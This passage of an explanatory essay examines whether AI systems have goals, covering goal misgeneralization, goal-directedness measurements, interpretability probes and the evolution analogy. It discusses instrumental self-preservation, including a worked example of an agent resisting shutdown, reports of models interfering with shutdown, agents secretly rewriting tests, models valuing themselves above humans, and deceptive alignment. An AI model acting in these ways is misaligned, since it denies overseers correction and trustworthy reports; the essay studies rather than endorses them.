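The simulation shows that selection for a single task can produce both kinds of brain. It can't show that only an integrated brain could have goals, because that claim depends on integrated information theory, which many researchers reject. Both animats steer toward small blocks, so both have a goal by the working definition. Selection seems to favour integration when the task is harder. When animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, which takes more memory, they evolved more integrated brains. Feedback let them do more with few elements, though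 Albantakis says that a large enough feedforward network could in principle solve any task.

Her criterion is hard to apply to a language model. The model computes each token in one direction through its layers, but that token then becomes part of the input for the next. Whether this is feedback within the system depends on whether the text counts as part of the system, and there is no agreed way to draw that boundary.

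### Do survival drives need evolution?

The prediction that AI systems won't try to survive doesn't depend on any of these definitions. Zador and LeCun's argument was that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to survive or dominate with it. Animals have such drives because their ancestors needed them. Karpathy supports this kind of view with a comparison of what shaped animals and what shaped language models:

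| | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Main pressure | Surviving and reproducing in a dangerous world | Imitating human text |
| Further pressures | Dealing with allies and rivals, exploring | Earning rewards on tasks, getting approval from users |
| Resulting tendencies | Self-preservation, fear, anger, a desire for status and power | Taking on any style or role, guessing what a task rewards, flattery |
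| Cost of failing at a task | Possibly death | Much less, so abilities can stay uneven |

The comparison gives a good reason not to expect an AI system to fear death or crave status merely because it is intelligent. Nothing in a language model's training resembles generations of animals fleeing predators. But a system without evolved drives may still have a reason to stay in operation.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later argued in more detail, that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep itself running. A system usually can't pursue its goal after it is switched off, so a system that can plan may try to prevent this even if it places no value on its own existence. The same reasoning applies to money, computing power and influence, which are useful for many different goals. A system could seek power because it is useful, without any desire for status.

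Suppose a software agent has a 90% chance of finishing a repair if it keeps running, and there is a 20% chance that someone will shut it down first. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If it can prevent the shutdown by spending some time, leaving an 85% chance of finishing, then preventing it serves the goal. But if another agent would take over after a shutdown and finish the repair with 88% probability, the chance of success without resistance is 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 89.6%, and resisting would make success less likely.

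The argument is therefore about getting the goal achieved, and self-preservation follows only when the system is hard to replace. It also assumes that the system knows about the shutdown, can do something about it and has a goal that extends beyond the present. A model whose goal is to finish the repair unless its user tells it to stop has no reason to resist when the user does so. Within these limits the argument is strong, whether evolution, training or a programmer produced the goal.

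In the organisational account, the bacterium seeks sugar because sugar keeps it alive. The order of explanation is reversed for the software agent, which would keep itself running in order to finish the repair. A system could therefore act to preserve itself without having a life to preserve in Jaeger's sense.

Language models could also pick up survival motives that evolved in humans, because they are trained on human writing. That writing is full of characters who fear death, plead for their lives or fight for power, and it includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models have purposes, but they say that pretraining on text people wrote for a purpose gives the models' output a similar structure. Karpathy's own comparison allows for this influence, since he says that models take in what humans have made and so remain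 rooted in animal intelligence.

In experiments, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though how often depends on the model and its instructions. This counts against the prediction that systems without an evolutionary past will never act to stay in operation, but it doesn't show why the models resist. A model that resists only to finish its work should stop when the work is done or a good replacement is available. A model that resists because it imitates human stories should resist more when its situation resembles such a story. If a model kept resisting in all these conditions, even with nothing left to accomplish, its behavior would look much more like an animal's drive to survive.

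## Do networks trained by gradient descent have goals?

One case of a model resisting shutdown rarely shows what the model was steering toward. Researchers therefore change a network's circumstances, read its internal activity and ask it to choose between outcomes. These methods correspond to three tests, each stricter than the last:

1. Does the network still reach the same outcome when circumstances change?
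2. Does it contain a representation of that outcome, or of a way to reach it, that steers its behaviour?
3. Does it prefer the same outcomes across many situations, however someone describes them?

A network that keeps reaching the same outcome in new circumstances has a goal by the working definition. An internal plan would be evidence that the behaviour isn't just a collection of reflexes. Stable preferences would help predict what the network will do in untested situations.

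### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play it by reinforcement learning. The character always started on the left, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The networks received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. A program generated the levels, so memorising a sequence of moves would not work.

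After training, the experimenters put the coin in random places. The networks still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going for the coin and going right had always led to the same reward, and the networks had learned to go right.

The agents still picked up many coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

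More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the networks much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent went for coins placed anywhere in a level.

It is harder to say what the original networks were steering toward. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Yet in doing so it passed the place, just before the wall, where the network's estimate of future reward was highest. A visible coin made no measurable difference to that estimate.

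Running right is a weak example of a goal, because a rule such as "go right, and jump if something is in the way" could produce much of it. A maze experiment in the same paper is more convincing. A simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the mouse still went to that corner in mazes it had never seen. Getting there can mean going left or down first, so a preferred direction isn't enough to explain the behavior.

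In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it tried to collect the keys shown in its inventory, in a corner of the screen.

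Langosco and colleagues also tried to distinguish a system with the wrong goal from one that has stopped working. In a small grid world, they compared the explanation that a system was heading for some square with the explanation that it was following an arbitrary table of moves. They calculated the probability of the system's route under each explanation, averaging over the possible squares or tables. For a system that went to where its target used to be, the negative logarithm of the probability was 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, so the route was about e^15.9, or 8 million, times as probable if the system was heading for a square. For a system that got stuck when its starting point changed, the figures were 72 and 69, and the method gave only a 7% probability that it had a goal.

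These experiments are strong evidence that training can produce steering, even toward an outcome that the reward was not meant to encourage.

### Does a language model do its best?

With a language model, people can state the goal in the prompt and see how hard the model works toward it. A low score might only mean that the task was too difficult, however. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

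goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Choosing at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm. If it builds a tower of 16.4 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.4 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.7. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

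Everitt and colleagues measured the models' capabilities by testing each part of the task separately. For example, they asked a model only to estimate the height of one block. Each measurement had a random error of about 10%, and the model could measure the block any number of times. Averaging four measurements would halve the error.

Every model took fewer measurements when it had to estimate heights as part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built poorly matched towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

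Everitt and colleagues tested these models in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about today's models. A low score also doesn't mean that a model has no goals, because the formula covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the model to give short answers or finish quickly, which could compete with measuring blocks carefully.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a way to measure goal-directedness without knowing the goal. Xu and Rivera created thousands of small artificial worlds. In half, they chose rewards at random and calculated the best moves for earning them. In the other half, they chose the moves themselves at random. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart. If the classifier gives a 90% probability that some behaviour came from pursuing a reward, that behaviour's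 goal-directedness is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The most useful clue was whether the system stayed in place, which reward-seeking systems did less often. Xu and Rivera also tried a version on the language model Llama-2-7B, but there the classifier only distinguished between models that had learned from different amounts of feedback per text, which is far from detecting a goal.

### Long tasks, and whose goal they serve

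Newer models can keep working toward an outcome through much longer tasks. The research organisation METR measures this with a "50% time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model spends working. METR gives models over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to their successes and failures.

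In May 2026, METR reported a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the figure is best read as a rough lower bound.

Success at such tasks is good evidence of steering. METR's typical example of a task that takes several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. A fixed routine would fail at the first unexpected error, so the model has to keep changing what it does to get the program working.

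But we can't tell from this success whose goal the model is pursuing. A program can check the results of METR's tasks, so a model could score well by aiming for working software, aiming only to pass or imitating a programmer, as with the model rewarded for passing tests. METR's reviewers look for runs in which a model got its score in an unintended way, which they would have little reason to do if a good score always meant that the model was trying to do the task as intended. In August 2026, METR also reported on AI agents that, during a test, had pursued an aim nobody had set for them.

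One way to separate these possibilities is to ask what the model would do if a particular outcome were certain to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be equally willing to take another action that was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If her car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

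One could try this method on an agent that repairs software. Suppose another program has already fixed the fault, but the tests still fail because they contain a typing error. If the agent checks the repair, reports the error and stops, it was probably aiming for working software. If it secretly rewrites the tests so that they always pass, it was probably aiming for passing tests. The method assumes that an agent changes its behaviour whenever it would gain by doing so, so an agent that rewrites tests out of habit would wrongly appear to be aiming for passing tests.

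### Plans inside a puzzle-solving network

Looking inside a network can help tell habits from plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

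The network was "model-free", meaning that its designers had not given it a separate component for predicting the results of its moves. If it planned ahead, it must have learned to during training. The experimenters looked for plans with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square, one probe read the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all. Another read the direction in which the player would next push a box off it.

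The probes predicted these future events far better than similar classifiers that were given only the board. Their predictions for all the squares together usually formed connected paths for the player and from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the network first marked out a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the experimenters made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the predictions became more accurate as the network kept computing, so it seems to have used the extra time to improve its plan.

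A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues changed the plans to see whether the network's behavior changed too. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. To the squares on the short route, they added the pattern of activity that corresponds to the probe's answer "never". To the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the correct direction. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random patterns of similar strength.

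| Change to the plan | Layer | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player takes the long route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Player takes the long route | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Player takes the long route | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Player pushes a box the long way | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Player pushes a box the long way | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Player pushes a box the long way | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

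This is strong evidence that the plans steer the network's behaviour. The changes altered the network's route, but it still put every box on a target, as we would expect if the plan serves a goal. However, the experimenters did not find and change a representation of the goal itself, for instance to make the network leave one box off its target.

The plans were also unusually easy to find, because the network's internal activity has the same 8-by-8 layout as the board. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a second game and a second type of network, but leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in any environment.

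Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied model-free networks in a world more like an animal's. The agent had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators in an area of 96 by 96 squares, but it could see only 9 by 11 squares at a time. Its reward depended on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half of their maximum. In each new area, the agent first explored in widening loops and later returned to food patches by direct routes. It preferred patches where it had eaten less often and avoided those where it had met more predators.

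When the experimenters replaced the network with one that had no memory from one step to the next, the agent did much worse. It therefore needed information about the past, but this is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban experiment, because losing memory would also hurt an agent that doesn't plan and just heads back to wherever it last found food. The designers also trained some of the networks to keep track of their own position, and without this extra training those networks did worse in large areas.

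### Looking for a goal inside a language model

Language models are harder to interpret because their internal activity isn't laid out like a map. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model GPT-OSS-20B had to navigate to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. It saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time.

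The agent's behaviour was good evidence that it steered towards the goal. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But it also picked up a key in 17% of runs on grids without a door, where the key was useless. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs.

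Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity. The probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On the largest grids, they placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average. The model had therefore encoded the goal's approximate location.

The model had also encoded some of its coming moves. A probe could predict its next move 66% of the time after it had finished reasoning, compared with 42% before it started and 25% for guessing. Predictions of longer sequences were poor, though better than guessing. The best probe got all of the next five moves right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

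Arghal and colleagues suggest that many of the model's mistakes came from an imprecise picture of the grid, not from failing to pursue the goal. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been right on the grid that the probes reconstructed. But on an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so a wrong move could easily fit the reconstruction by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the reconstruction accurately recorded what the model believed. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced an imprecise position to a single square. When they allowed several likely positions for the model and the goal, more of the moves fitted the reconstructed grids, though this looser standard is also easier to meet.

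The evidence that these representations steer the model is much weaker than the evidence for the Sokoban network. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the player was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the positions where the probes worked, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is almost the same as showing it a different grid, so this result doesn't isolate a representation of the goal.

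### Do models have stable preferences?

A model can steer toward a square on a grid because someone asked it to. If it also has preferences of its own, they should show up when it chooses between outcomes that nobody has told it to pursue. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked repeatedly and in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

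They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with one scale of value, or utility. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 1.0 and y of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.6), so the model should choose x about 73% of the time. The better a single set of utilities fits the model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

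A simpler check is to look for cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to a holiday and the holiday to the parrot. If a model answered at random, a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models were also more decisive. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", and they report that some models valued themselves above humans.

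The low rate of cycles shows that the answers contain a ranking, but a model could have a ranking without having a goal. It could learn a sensible order of outcomes from text about what people want, yet do nothing to bring those outcomes about. These are also stated preferences, and the model gives up nothing by choosing "A". A better test would be whether the model gives up something, such as points in a game, to get the outcome it ranks higher.

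Averaging can also hide instability. Suppose one model prefers x to y 70% of the time in either order. Another always chooses x when it comes first, but only 40% of the time when it comes second. Both average 70%, although the second model's answer depends heavily on the order. Likewise, if a small change in phrasing reverses a choice, an average over many phrasings can still look like a mild and orderly preference.

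There is good reason to doubt that language models behave consistently enough to have goals. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, notes that they may change their behaviour for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of the prompt. Ward is more willing to call a system an agent if it pursues coherent goals robustly in many different environments. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models answered more consistently across variations of the same question. But to count as a goal, a preference should also persist in situations very different from a question with two options.

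### Does the model have goals, or only its characters?

Even perfectly stable answers might not reflect the model's own goals. A chatbot might play a character with goals, such as a helpful assistant, without having any goals itself, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Ward reports that many researchers doubt that language models could have mental states even in principle, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues have warned that human-sounding language can mislead us about them.

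The objection that a model may only be playing a character is strong against evidence from stated preferences. A model asked to play a pirate may rank gold, rum and a pardon consistently, but we wouldn't conclude that it wants rum. Similarly, a model that values itself above humans in its answers may be playing a machine from science fiction. A well-written character has coherent preferences, so we can't use coherent answers to determine whether the model has goals apart from the character's.

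The reply is weaker when applied to actions. A novelist who writes about a murderer kills nobody, but a model that plays a programmer does repair the program. If the model steers toward working software, then by the working definition it has that goal while it plays the part, even if it learned the part by imitation. Butlin would ask whether the model had also learned from the later effects of its actions. The reply doesn't apply to the networks that played CoinRun and Sokoban, because they learned from rewards and were not trained on human writing.

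Changing the character a model plays while keeping the task the same would help show whether a tendency belongs to the character or to the model. Care belongs to the character if the model works carefully as a surgeon but carelessly as a bored teenager, while a habit of stopping measurements too early belongs to the model if it appears in every role. Everitt and colleagues' results weakly suggest that such tendencies belong to the model, because some models were more goal-directed than others across different tasks, and encouragement changed their behaviour only partly. However, they did not vary the character systematically.

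GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to move toward useless keys may be a mixture of both. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, the model was steering toward the square it had been asked to reach, but an association learned from human writing about games also made it move toward the key.

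## Does human evolution show which goals AI systems will acquire?

GPT-OSS-20B's developers presumably never meant it to go out of its way for useless keys. Some AI safety researchers expect training to give far more capable systems unwanted goals too, with much worse consequences, and they often use human evolution to explain why. They assume that AI systems can have goals, unlike people who say that networks can't have them because they didn't evolve.

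### Doors or red things

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) start by distinguishing a system's purpose from its goal, much as a heart's function differs from an animal's goal. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. This is stricter than the working definition of a goal. The Sokoban network might qualify, because it seems to improve its plans as it computes, but the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun might not.

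Gradient descent is an optimiser too, because it searches for weights that lower the loss. If it produces a network that also searches for good plans, there are two optimisers, and their objectives can differ. Developers write only the loss or the reward, and the network's own objective is whatever happened to give good results in training.

Suppose an agent learns to get through mazes in which every door is red, and it earns 1 point for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would earn the same reward, so training on that reward can't select between them. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the two would go to different places. Hubinger and colleagues call a mismatch between the reward and the agent's objective a failure of inner alignment. A failure of outer alignment is a mismatch between the reward and what the developers want.

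Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate the inner kind. The argument from evolution goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants.
2. It produced human brains that steer toward food, sex, company and much else, but rarely toward having as many descendants as possible.
3. While people lived as their ancestors had, pursuing these things usually raised fitness, so the difference hardly showed.
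4. Technology then gave people ways to get what they want without any benefit to fitness, such as contraception.
5. Training likewise favours systems that earn reward during training, whatever they are steering toward.
6. An AI system may therefore behave well in training and pursue something else once it has options that it never had there.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this argument famous in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains that they use it against the natural assumption that developers who keep selecting for friendly behaviour will end up with friendly AI. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used the example of people's taste for sweet and fatty food. The small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large once they could make Oreos and Doritos.

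The economist Robin Hanson puts more weight on prediction when he paraphrases the book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). As he reads it, knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in other settings. Hardly anyone could have foreseen people's fondness for ice cream, for example, or the fondness of peacocks for huge, colourful tails.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on the analogy alone to conclude that everyone will die. They add that developers will miss many of the mismatches and be unable to fix all those they find, and that some will appear only after an AI has thought about its own goals or built other AIs. They also expect AI to gain abilities it didn't have in training. Those gains need not be as sudden as the human ones, whose suddenness Pope attributes to causes specific to evolution.

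### Is fitness a target at all?

If fitness was never a target, humans can't have missed it. *Concepts of Fitness and Selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and argues that under all four, fitness measures how intense selection is. That is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

Suppose a breeder likes pale moths and lets 90% of them breed, but only 60% of the dark ones. If every moth that breeds leaves 100 offspring, pale moths average 90 offspring and dark moths 60. These averages reflect how strongly she favours pale moths, but it would be odd to say that she is breeding moths for fitness, because dark moths would have had the higher average if she had preferred them.

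In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist compares human evolution to cattle breeding. Farmers breed cows for milk, and nobody thinks the milk is an accidental result of breeding for fitness. The optimist argues that our ancestors' surroundings likewise selected them for mating, hunting, gathering, making allies and avoiding disease. People still want most of these things, so the human case looks much more like training a system for something and getting it.

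Natural selection also favours different traits at different times. For example, dark moths spread in sooty English cities, and pale ones returned once the air was cleaner. A developer can reward the same thing throughout training, so one could argue that AI should be better aligned with its training than humans are with natural selection.

Defenders reply that the name doesn't matter. A man who knows how genes spread can work out that donating to sperm banks would give him many more descendants, and he still doesn't do it. An intelligent system can therefore understand what the process that shaped it favoured without wanting the same thing.

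They also reply that old motives can lead to new behaviour. People have always feared death and cared about their families, but for most of history nobody could do much about smallpox. Then the same motives led people to manufacture vaccines and set up international campaigns, and smallpox disappeared. Selection had never favoured any of those actions. Similarly, an AI could keep the motives training gave it and still do things nobody had seen in training.

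This example can also be reassuring, because new behaviour is a problem only if the motive behind it was wrong to begin with. People thousands of years ago would not have understood vaccines, but they would have understood wanting to get rid of a disease and would probably have been delighted.

The objection refutes the idea that evolution aimed at one thing and failed, but the human case can still be described as either a success or a failure. Someone who drinks a diet cola is doing what selection favoured if it favoured liking sweetness, but not if it favoured getting energy. Because evolution has no intentions, nothing settles which description is right.

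We can find out what an AI system was meant to do by asking its developers. If they want working software and the model learns to pass tests by any means, it hasn't learned what they wanted, even though they rewarded it for passing tests. Critics have shown that human evolution is a poor measure of how badly training can miss its intended goal, but an AI system can still fail to do what its developers intended.

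### Rewarding an idea that the learner has

Our ancestors had no concept of fitness, so natural selection could not connect a reward to it. Pope's *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* argues that modern AI systems differ because they encounter human values directly in training and will understand them. A language model's training data includes millions of descriptions of what people consider kind, honest or cruel, so training could strengthen a connection between a concept such as honesty and the model's behavior.

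Pope makes a similar point about ice cream. The ancestral environment had none, so evolution could not penalise our ancestors for wanting it. But researchers who notice that a model has acquired an unwanted goal can change its training to discourage it.

However, a model can understand a value without having it. For example, it needs a good grasp of honesty to write a convincing liar. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (If Anyone Builds It) points out that a model can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and can imitate friendly people without being friendly.

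Even so, Pope's objection removes a large part of the evidence, because humans show only what happens when the learner can't represent what selection favours. The man who doesn't visit the sperm bank understands what selection favours, but he learned it long after selection had shaped his motives.

Defenders of the analogy could answer that many things developers want from AI are also hard to represent. "Do what people would want if they thought carefully about it" is much vaguer than "don't swear at the user". A model's concept may match the developers' in every ordinary case but differ in the cases that matter most. This is a good reason for caution, but it comes from thinking about AI systems, and evolution adds little to it.

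### Breeding dogs and hens

Selective breeding is a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection is. A dog breeder decides which animals reproduce, watches how the puppies behave and changes the plan if they bite. AI developers have even more control. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution*, a forum comment, notes that developers choose both the training data and the reward for each action, which evolution cannot do.

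Breeding has worked fairly well, and the optimist in *The Standard Analogy* gives loyal dogs and meaty livestock as examples. If breeders selected dogs for intelligence as well as for loyalty and friendliness, the optimist would expect them to stay roughly loyal and friendly even as they became cleverer than us.

The pessimist answers with cases where breeding went wrong. When researchers selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of limiting their breeding. When breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive.

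Suppose five hens in a coop lay 5 eggs each a week, 25 in all. One starts bullying the others, which leaves more food for her. She now lays 6 eggs and the other four lay 3 each, so the total drops to 18. A breeder who picks the best layer picks the bully, and her daughters are likely to be bullies too. The breeder wanted more eggs but selected for laying more than the neighbours. Choosing whole coops by their total output would remove the bully's advantage.

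The optimist thinks such results surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought carefully about what the selection favours. That may be true of hens, which have few possible tricks. But thinking that carefully is a high standard for developers who train a model on millions of varied tasks, since the model might be able to raise its score on each one in an unintended way.

A breeder can also miss traits that nobody checks. A tiger's coat is bright orange to us but hard for deer to tell from green leaves. Selection hid tigers from animals with poor colour vision, so the coat's visibility to anyone else didn't matter. Likewise, if developers test only whether a model's answers sound honest to human raters, the model could differ from an honest one in ways the raters can't see.

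Developers can correct only the faults they notice. In what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a system could understand what its training rewards and go along with it only as a means to its own objective. Early humans could not have done this, because nobody knew about natural selection. Dogs don't hide their character from breeders in order to be bred, either. The comparisons with human evolution and dog breeding may therefore make training look safer than it is, although neither shows how likely deception would be.

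Some situations are also hard to test in advance. Developers can't give a model real power over a country to see what it does, and a clever model may recognise a staged version. Dog breeders didn't face this problem, because dogs were never going to hold that kind of power.

### More control, and more room for tricks

Gradient descent shapes a network in far more detail than breeding shapes a dog. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* doubts that anyone could breed an animal to speak perfect English, because breeding can only work with existing traits and is too slow to build new ones from nothing. But developers train language models to produce perfect English starting from random weights.

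The optimist attributes the odd mix of human desires to sparse feedback. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, however they did it, so any drives that worked were good enough. Pretraining gives a model the right answer for billions of passages of text, which leaves much less room for strange solutions. The optimist adds that training seems to favour simple solutions, and that the simplest program that predicts text well may be just a predictor, with no aims of its own.

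Reinforcement learning gives less detailed feedback, but developers often penalise a model for moving far from its pretrained version. The usual penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums p ln(p/q) over all possible outputs, where p is an output's new probability and q is its probability in the pretrained model.

Suppose a model has two possible answers and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the unusual one to 50%. If the pretrained model gave that answer one time in ten, the divergence is about 0.5. If it gave it one time in a million, the divergence is about 6.2, so the penalty is about twelve times as large. A high enough reward can still make the model very different, but learning behaviour that people almost never describe carries a large penalty.

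The optimist concludes that a little reinforcement learning isn't very dangerous if most of a model's abilities come from pretraining. This argument weakens as developers use more reinforcement learning to produce those abilities.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that the extra detail is a reason for concern. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A small genome can't hold a complete guide to faking friendship, so genes that made people actually care about their friends achieved the same effect more simply. A language model has room for a vast number of conversational patterns, so it could learn what a good friend would say in each situation without caring about anyone.

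Shuvaev and colleagues' simulated runners give this idea slight support, because networks built from a small "genome" ran normally instead of tumbling. But tumbling is very different from faking friendship. The site also acknowledges that gradient descent somewhat favors simple solutions, and nobody knows whether real or imitated care is simpler for a model trained on so much text about both.

This argument also weakens the original analogy. If natural selection and gradient descent differ so much that selection produces real friends and gradient descent might not, we can't expect to predict from human goals which goals training will produce. According to the site, running evolution again from the level of jellyfish would almost certainly not lead to human values. Lions, for instance, routinely kill other lions' cubs. This supports the claim that AI goals are hard to predict, but it also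 makes human evolution a weak guide to what those goals will be.

### Growing up under inherited rewards

A person's upbringing is an even closer comparison. As in Byrnes's comparison, evolution corresponds to AI researchers and one person's learning to one training run. The forum comment on our advantage over evolution adds that evolution can't correct a misplaced reward or arrange better experiences when a child starts to go wrong. It can only change the inherited reward circuits slightly for the next generation.

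The inherited rewards then correspond to the rewards that developers choose, and an adult's values correspond to the trained model's goals. People do tend to value what their reward circuits favoured. A child who enjoys company and feels good when others are pleased usually grows into an adult who cares about friends. Parents also pass on much of what they intend, such as not hitting people, though they control neither the child's reward circuits nor most of the child's experiences.

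Developers have more control over rewards than parents do. Children can find it rewarding to bully someone or get away with a lie, and parents can't stop them from finding it rewarding. Developers can choose not to reward a model for bullying or lying, as long as they can recognise the behaviour.

But upbringing also fails in ways that should worry developers. Some children learn to behave well only when an adult is watching. Drugs can take over a person's reward circuits and displace nearly everything else they cared about. Children also start with inherited social feelings that a network may not have, and parents may usually succeed more because of those feelings than because of how they raise their children. The comparison suggests that rewards can shape values quite reliably, but not that they will do so in a learner very different from a human.

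### How narrow is the target?

Defenders of the analogy can accept nearly all of these differences. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* does, but says they don't change the lesson. Evolution is our only example of an outer process producing a general intelligence, and that intelligence didn't care about what the process had selected for. The pessimist concludes that developers can't assume a system will want what they trained it for.

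The optimist agrees that nobody should assume this, but thinks people can predict what a given kind of training will produce. For example, aliens watching early humans could have guessed that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequency. The pessimist replies that sensible aliens would also predict that today's chatbots will care about things humans have no words for, rather than about being helpful and honest.

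They disagree mainly about how exact the goals of a very powerful AI would have to be. The pessimist supposes that a future in which people survive requires getting 100 yes-or-no choices, or 100 bits, right. A random guess would succeed about once in 10^30 tries. Even a method that settled 90 of the bits would leave only a one in 1,024 chance of guessing the rest. The optimist suspects that getting close could still be worth a lot, just as a good approximation of a lost Shakespeare play would be worth having.

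The figure of 100 bits is an assumption that nothing about human evolution supports. Training data also contains far more than 100 bits, but it may not settle the right choices. A model could learn everything about tone and grammar from a trillion words and still get one crucial choice wrong, because the right and wrong options both fit every example.

### A possibility without a probability

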